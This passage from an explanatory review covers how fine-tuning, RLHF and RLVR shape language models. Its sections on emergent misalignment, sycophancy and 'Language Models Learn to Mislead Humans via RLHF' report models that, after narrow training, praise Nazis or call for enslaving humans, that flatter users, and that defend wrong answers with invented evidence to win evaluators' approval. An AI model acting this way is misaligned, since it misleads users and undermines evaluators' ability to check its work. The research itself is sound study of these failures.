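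The same researchers tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. For each event they wrote a question that required a further step. One question asked for the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, so the model had to identify Miley Cyrus and then Billy Ray Cyrus. They compared the base model with a copy already fine-tuned on older multi-step questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

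| Model | No new facts | Facts added by fine-tuning | Facts given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Copy trained on multi-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Fine-tuning clearly can add facts. This refutes the claim that models learn *all* their knowledge in pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely". Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that the earlier reasoning practice made the model better at absorbing new facts, but their results only partly support this. Adding facts by fine-tuning raised the base model's score by 25 points and the practised copy's by 28. The practice made a much larger difference when the facts were in the prompt: the base model gained 22 points and the practised copy 44.

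Later papers distinguish form from ability in similar ways. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models is in a small set of stylistic tokens, but finds that reasoning may be less superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to add only the superficial part of the change to a base model. This made the model safer and less toxic, but a gap with the tuned model remained on GSM8k and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

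The dispute has lasted partly because "knowledge", "capability" and "format" are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces them with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the pretrained model, so a prompt, a handful of training examples and a small change to the weights can all keep it short. With only a base model, the program can be megabytes or gigabytes long. After post-training, a few kilobytes (about a page or two of text) are often enough.

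This makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. If a few kilobytes of further information are enough to bring out a skill, the model had learned nearly all of it in pretraining. A skill that takes a gigabyte to bring out can't come from a change of format alone, even if the base model makes it much easier to learn.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also change behaviour that the dataset contains no examples of. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But when the researchers asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code, it sometimes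 said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On questions they chose to bring out misaligned answers, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The questions were chosen for this purpose, so these rates don't show how often the models would misbehave in everyday use.

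Training on secure code in much the same way didn't produce the effect, so code alone doesn't explain it. Training a model to comply with harmful requests didn't produce it either. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests, so the training hadn't simply removed their safeguards.

One control experiment used the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for example to teach a class about security. The broad misalignment did not appear, even though the answers and the loss function were unchanged. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Insecure code looks like help rather than sabotage when the user has asked for it.

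The effect doesn't require code. In another experiment, the researchers had a language model continue lists of numbers under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then deleted the instruction and kept the numbers, which often included 666 and 911. Fine-tuning on these lists also produced misaligned answers, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in the form of Python code also made their answers misaligned more often. The effect of the training therefore depended on the context.

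*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model has already received. An experiment by Betley and colleagues counts against this as a full explanation. They fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no safety training, and it too gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. However, the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place the questions inside a web program. Some answers, such as code for a pop-up message inviting people to join a cult, could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

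### The same answers under a different instruction

If what a model learns from an answer depends on the context, developers should be able to change what it learns by changing the context. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, they added an instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed it when they tested the model.

The researchers began with a harmless example, rewriting the answers to GSM8k maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated prompts in capitalised Spanish. They then trained another copy on the same data, but put "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem. Without that instruction, this copy answered new prompts in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish,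 with almost no capitalised answers.

In another experiment, half the answers in the dataset were in Spanish and half were in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to answer in French.

Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the training text is to the model. Their explanation follows from the slope of the loss, which is steeper when the correct word is less probable. Suppose that without the instruction, the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.1%. The loss is 6.9 nats and the push on the word's score is 0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but the capital letters are as surprising as before, so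 the push towards them is just as large.

This explains why the instruction weakens the training signal, but the loss doesn't determine which language the model uses without the instruction. The training examples constrain only the probability of an answer *given* the instruction, so a model could fit them equally well and answer in either language when the instruction is absent. The result therefore also depends on inductive bias, which affects how changes made in one context carry over to another.

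The method also worked on emergent misalignment. When the training data included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The same instruction worked for examples of cheating on tasks and for answers in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those answers were harmless, but training on them without the instruction had also produced some misalignment.

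The instruction prevented the broad effect when it described the assistant as adding subtle errors to its code. A placebo with very similar wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not prevent it, so adding just any text at the start was not enough.

In another test, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it. To work, an instruction apparently has to make the behaviour more likely, as the surprise explanation requires.

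Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour from the model. Tan and colleagues could still bring out misaligned answers with various instructions, including "You write insecure code", which contains no request for malice and hadn't appeared in training. They found a similar pattern in models trained on insecure code meant for teaching. They find some of these results mysterious. In both cases, a model that passes the ordinary test may still behave badly in another context.

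These controls matter to the dispute about objectives because they keep the loss function and the answers fixed. What the models learned still depended on what each answer implied in its context. If imitation only made a model more likely to produce the text in its examples, the same insecure code should have had much the same effect whether or not the user requested it.

### Characters from pretraining

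One explanation is that a base model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, from honest experts to fictional villains, and fine-tuning selects among these characters. "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, popularised the idea of distinguishing the model from the characters it produces, much as a simulation differs from the things in it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, develop this into an account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim no originality for the idea and credit janus, among others. On their account, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of what users see. One can then predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

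A strict version treats fine-tuning as a calculation with probabilities. Each example changes the weight of a character c according to

new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × probability that c would give this answer to this prompt

Suppose the model gives some weight to each of three possible programmers, one careful, one careless and one malicious. When no one asks for a security flaw, the careful programmer puts one in 1% of answers, the careless one in 20% and the malicious one in 80%. When a user asks for a flaw, each provides one 90% of the time. The table shows how the programmers' weights would change.

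| Character | Before training | After 2 unrequested flaws | After 3 unrequested flaws | After 3 requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | 9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Careless | 0.9% | 33% | 12% | 0.9% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 58% | 88% | 0.1% |

When the user didn't request the flaws, the malicious programmer quickly becomes the best explanation for them. A malicious person would also give bad answers about other subjects, which would account for the broad misalignment. Requested flaws don't favor any of the characters, so the weight on each character stays the same.

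The calculation also shows why the strict version is too simple. Three examples nearly rule out the careful programmer. The real dataset had 6,000, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. A fourth character, who is decent except when writing code, would fit the examples as well as the malicious one. The outcome depends on how probable this character is under the model before fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

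Other results fit the looser account. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. In another, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they prompted it to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

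Evidence from inside the models is more direct. A 2025 study of GPT-4o by Wang and others, described by Marks and colleagues, found a feature that became more active after training on insecure code. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more frequent, and weakening it made them less so. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models, connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they strengthened single features in models that had been behaving well, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also restore misaligned models almost to normal.

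These interventions show that the features can control the behaviour. They don't show that choosing among ready-made characters is all that fine-tuning does.

### Evidence against simple selection

The meaning of the training examples doesn't fully predict their effect. Vetter and colleagues asked whether ordinary human writing could cause emergent misalignment, and found that relevant content wasn't enough. The structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of a language model, was also important. If fine-tuning only selected the character that best matched the content, structure and phrasing should matter less.

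*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in April 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. It is hard to say what sort of person would write those numbers, so the usual question about character doesn't help predict this result.

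Fine-tuning may also damage the characters a model can play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful data became worse at playing different characters. When they filled in questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered repeated questions less consistently. In Qwen3-235B, the internal representations of different characters also varied along fewer dimensions after this training. If the training had only switched the model from one character to another, the other characters should have remained intact.

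*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can explain everything the model does. Some mistakes hardly seem to come from a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then said yes and apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent assistant and failed, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but very little could count against the account if human-like answers support it and strange ones are treated as failed performances.

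It is also unclear how much post-training adds beyond selection. Marks and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, and another in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as GPT-2 continued Piper's question about a president. This suggests that post-training had taught the model to act as the assistant mainly when the chat format is present.

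But the separation isn't complete. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a probability problem (heads), which the model tends to prefer, and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model had to continue the user's message, not answer it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and it favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task across many variants. The base version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, as expected for a fair coin, so post-training had changed predictions outside the assistant's own turns. Since Claude's post-training includes more than supervised fine-tuning, the experiment can't show which stage was responsible.

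## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and sounding human

Supervised fine-tuning needs people who can write good answers, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only needs people who can choose between answers a model has written. Choosing is often easier, since many people can tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to write either. The feedback is coarser, though, because RLHF usually gives the model one score for a whole answer, while supervised fine-tuning gives it a loss at every token.

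Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for producing replies that raters prefer, whether or not they sound human. Raters may well prefer replies that few people would write, such as a patient, well-organised answer to a rude question.

### From comparisons to a reward

The process starts with a prompt and two answers from the model. A rater chooses the better one, and developers collect many thousands of these choices. They then fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, r, for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

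P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Developers train the reward model on the raters' choices with cross-entropy loss, which is again lowest when the predicted probabilities are accurate. If 60% of raters prefer A, this happens when A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

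Only differences between rewards matter. Adding 100 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Raters would therefore probably choose an answer with a high reward over the alternatives, but the reward doesn't show that the answer is good or true.

### The best possible solution

The last step is reinforcement learning, with scores from the reward model. If nothing held the model back, it could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write q₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y to some prompt, and q(y) for the new model's. Training tries to maximise

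Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y)/q₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and β sets how much it counts. The best solution is

q*(y) = q₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. To see why this is the best solution, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

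β ln Z − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y)/q*(y) )

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The second subtracts another KL divergence, so the objective is highest when q = q*.

Suppose the starting model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a full explanation 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the curt answer 0 and the explanation 2.

| β | Curt answer | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% |
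| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

At β = 1, the explanation's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 before rescaling, while the curt answer's stays at 0.9. Dividing both by their total of 1.64 gives 45% for the explanation and 55% for the curt answer. Halving β squares the factor of e², which makes the explanation the usual answer.

This ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so it can never produce an answer to which that model gave zero probability. In practice, language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million would need a reward advantage of about 13.8β to become as likely as one that started out almost certain. The model would also have to produce it during training before the reward model could score it. Real training doesn't reach the ideal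 solution, and an update made for one prompt changes answers to others, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether reinforcement learning can add abilities.

A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(q*(y)/q₀(y)) + β ln Z, and subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels the last term. Developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train directly on the raters' choices. With perfect data and training, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but it usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF scores new answers as the model changes.

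### More helpful answers

Training on raters' preferences has made models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with RLHF, and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. People also preferred the models with RLHF to versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement didn't come entirely from the example answers.

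RLHF trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer, so when raters do prefer its answers, this mainly shows that the training worked as intended. But users generally do want answers that follow their instructions, so on that point the raters' preferences match the users' needs.

### Whether tuned models write like people

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that tuned models write less like people than base models do. This suggests that the purpose of tuning is not to make models sound human. They took 12,000 English texts, including podcast transcripts, news, fiction and academic articles, gave each model about 500 words from each, and had it write 500 more in the same style. They then compared the results with the next 500 words of the human original, using 66 features of grammar and style.

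Base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most of these features about as often as people did. The instruction-tuned versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a denser style with more nouns. GPT-4o used present participle clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") 5.3 times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" and "consumption", about twice as often. It used "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, 155 times as often. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

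A simple statistical classifier could distinguish people's texts from a base model's about 75% of the time, and did much better with tuned models. A more flexible classifier could recognise the base models' texts too. Base models also tended to repeat words, and one wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document.

The comparison between the two versions of Llama 3 is informative because both come from the same pretraining. It somewhat favours the base version, because the task was to continue a passage, which is what pretraining teaches. Reinhart and colleagues also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning, because both happened between the two versions.

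Other measurements show an effect in the same direction. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model closest to human writing overall was a base version of Llama 3.1. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which summarises that benchmark, adds that the models did better in English than in Czech and that they share no single "AI language". Sampling also mattered. When continuing a text, GPT-3.5 did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0, where it always chose the most likely token.

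### Why answers become more alike

Human writing is also varied, and post-training often reduces variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this mode collapse in *Verbalized Sampling*. In their example, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all gave the same joke when asked for one about coffee.

The formula for the optimum explains part of this. Suppose two synonyms are equally likely before training, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The optimal model uses the first word 60% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5, and 98% at β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO both exaggerate majority preferences in this way when the penalty is weak. A small β exaggerates the raters' preferences much as a low temperature exaggerates the differences between a model's probabilities.

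The penalty does little to keep the less popular word in use, because it averages over the new model's answers, and an answer the new model no longer gives adds nothing to it. If the old model used the two synonyms equally often and the new one always uses the first, the penalty is only 0.69β. In pretraining, by contrast, a model that gave zero probability to a word people do use would have an infinite loss.

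Zhang and colleagues add another cause, which is raters' tendency to favour familiar text over less typical text that is just as good. They argue that even a perfect reward model would pass this bias on. Suppose that familiarity adds α × ln q₀(y) to an answer's reward. The factor e^(r/β) then includes q₀(y) raised to the power α/β, which multiplies the q₀(y) already in the optimum. If α equals β, three equally good jokes with old probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 66%, 24% and 11%.

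It is harder to show in practice how much of the loss comes from preferences. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3 models to generate 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, then measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers release a copy after each training stage. The table follows two versions with 7 billion weights and shows changes in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

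| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Think learned from long reasoning examples written by only two other models and lost most of its variety before preference training began. Instruct's supervised training continued from Think's with a broader mixture of data, which restored some variety, and DPO then removed more. So the same method had different effects depending on the earlier data. Some of the preference data came from GPT models acting as judges, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much human taste contributes.

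Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone, so most of the lost variety was in mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, a language-model judge preferred both versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but they were also much more alike than the base model's, which may disappoint a reader who asks for sixteen.

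Less variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human texts they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found that newer tuned models wrote news with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older base models did, but those models differ in many ways besides tuning.

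### Passing for human on request

A model whose ordinary style is easy to recognise may still be able to pass for a person when asked to. In a standard Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with students and paid online participants.

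One version of the prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. With this prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 36% of games and Llama 3.1 405B in 38%. Adding an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang raised the figures to 73% and 56%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games and GPT-4o, without the persona, in 21%.

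Interrogators most often explained their choices by linguistic style, and much less often by knowledge or reasoning. More time didn't help them much. In a repeat with 15-minute games, they chose GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

The models passed only when given the persona. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later experiment casts some doubt on this. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a test in Finnish in which ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role prompt from the instructions given to the human players. The researchers added only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human's. In 36 games, 17 judges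 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine as the human and 3 were undecided.

The sample is small, and the results vary enough that the judges' true accuracy could be about two in three. The test therefore shows that the model was hard to detect, but not that it was undetectable. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings or probed the known weaknesses of language models.

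None of these tests compared a model before and after RLHF, so they can't show what that stage contributed. Together with the evidence on style, they suggest that post-training makes the model's default voice less like ordinary human writing, but also teaches the model to follow instructions, including an instruction to write like a shy twenty-year-old.

### Learning to agree

Training on human approval can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. If raters slightly prefer encouraging answers, the reward model will learn that preference, and a small β will greatly amplify it, just as it does with a preference between synonyms.

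The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that such biases are often outside the criteria developers give to raters, so nobody thinks to check for them. It also describes raters who reward length or formatting, or who give too much weight to an answer's opening. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' excessive preference for flattery, padding and vague language to patterns in the comparisons used to train them. It proposes adding pairs in which the flattering or padded answer is explicitly marked as worse.

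The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. This would be expected if users' own preferences caused the problem. However, the update combined several changes, so it wasn't a controlled test of the new reward.

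More controlled experiments show that RLHF isn't the only source of sycophancy. In 2022, Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic found that a base model repeated users' stated opinions about as often as models trained with various amounts of RLHF. Models could learn this in pretraining from online discussions between people who agree with one another. In 2023, researchers at Google found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions increased sycophancy in their models. That year, Mrinank Sharma and others at Anthropic reported that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during it. Some of OpenAI's older base models, by contrast, showed no sycophancy in tests.

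Sycophancy can come from human text, from example answers or from rewards, and the mixture differs between models. Newer base models are less useful for separating these causes because their pretraining text includes conversations with earlier assistants. A base model may therefore have picked up from the web a habit that another model originally learned through RLHF.

### Answers that persuade without being right

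A reward model trained on human judgement can't reliably tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training therefore teaches models to give answers that look correct but aren't. They trained models with 7 billion weights on two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

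For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was a general model trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The other was trained on human judgements of arguments about this kind of passage. The researchers had too few human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests. They chose simple tests because people who checked programs tended to write simple ones too. New evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

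| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The models also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite containing errors.

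The evaluators could check little in three minutes, as their starting error rates of above 40% on the questions show. A longer limit might have weakened the effect. More seriously, researchers who had reviewed the experiment's code reported on the forum LessWrong in 2025 that bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they didn't find support for the original claim. The training objective gives models an incentive to persuade whenever raters can't check an answer, but this experiment is an uncertain guide to how strongly ordinary RLHF produces that behaviour.

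### Confidence before and after

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its probabilities imply, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be right. Cross-entropy loss encourages this in pretraining, but RLHF's objective has no term that does. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* points out that RLHF pushes the model to put very high probability on preferred answers, and therefore to be highly confident in almost everything it writes.

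In an early example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities on a broad multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, but matched much less well after post-training. If a well-calibrated model's probability for its chosen answers rises from 70% to 95% without the model learning anything new, it will still be right only 70% of the time.

The information about uncertainty may survive this change. With two possible answers, raising the temperature to about 3.5 turns 95% back into 70%. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that a higher temperature largely restored the calibration of a model trained with RLHF. This suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the differences in probability between answers and preserved much of the information about which answers were doubtful.

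## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers, so training doesn't need example text to imitate or raters to judge the answers. Of the objectives developers commonly use, this one is the furthest from next-token prediction. But training starts from a model already trained on next-token prediction, and that model has to generate the attempts it learns from.

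### How the training works

Take a maths problem whose answer is 204. The model writes, say, 16 solutions, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it ends in 204 and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the tokens in the successful solutions more probable and the tokens in the failures less probable. The objective is to maximise

J(q) = E[ Σ q(y | x) · r(x, y) ]

where r is the reward, the sum covers every answer y that the model could write, and E is the average over problems x. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply the probability that the model gets a problem right.

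A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It calculates an advantage for the attempt,

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and then adjusts the weights as supervised fine-tuning would if the attempt were an example answer, except that it multiplies the adjustment by A. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

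GRPO also "clips" its updates. Once a token's probability is about 20% higher or lower than when the model wrote the attempt, pushing it further in the same direction has no effect.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a model on a typical mixture of tasks, with about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. The reward for a program was the share of tests it passed, or zero if it didn't compile or ran for more than five seconds. The model had only 1.5 billion weights and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. After about 16,000 GPU hours, its average scores were 14.7% higher in mathematics, 13.9% higher in coding and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles.

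Researchers agree that RLVR helps models get more answers right, but disagree about whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. For a single problem, the formula for the RLHF optimum seems to support the second view. With a reward of 0 or 1, ideal training would make wrong answers rarer and keep the correct ones in their original proportions relative to one another, so it would only filter what the starting model already writes. But the formula doesn't predict how training on one problem changes the model's answers to others.

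### Many attempts by the base model

To test whether an ability was already there, researchers give the base model many tries. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is about 92%. Failing a single attempt therefore doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem.

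Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Suppose also that after training it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The table shows the average over the two problems.

| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 57% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

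Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models when they compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on the mathematics benchmarks as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. The trend was much the same on the other tasks. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

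Lucky guesses could inflate such results. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution to five of six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved. Programming showed the same pattern as mathematics, and a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests, so luck probably isn't the main explanation.

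They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own more typical ones, although they checked only two problems. They conclude that current RLVR makes good solutions easier to sample but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning.

Imitation did better on this test. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. This counts against the view that imitation is shallow and that models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, though R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

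Whether training has created a new ability or made existing ones more reliable depends partly on whether one looks at single steps or the whole task. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. If errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, it completes the proof about once in 56 million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, it completes the proof 7.7% of the time. Training has made existing skills more reliable, but in any practical sense it has also created the ability to write the proof. Since a language model gives every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, saying that an ability was "already in the base model" means little without a stated number of attempts.

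### Longer training and new combinations

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. ProRL, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, argued that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe recount this argument in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026).

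The NVIDIA report *Scaling Up RL* shows one way to keep such training going. Models tend to settle on a narrow set of answers early, after which their attempts are too similar to learn from. A penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this narrowing, but eventually limits the model's improvement. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the starting model in this comparison with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that each new stage could move further from the original. But the reported gains are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the base model could have found the same answers with more tries.

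Another reply concerns the choice of tasks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented functions that transform strings of letters. For instance, f might reverse a string and g might double its first letter. They tested whether the model could apply one function to the result of another. In a blog post of the same name, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those but left it unable to combine them. When the training problems combined two functions, the model also learned to handle longer chains. The skill carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew, even though it had not practised combining them. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

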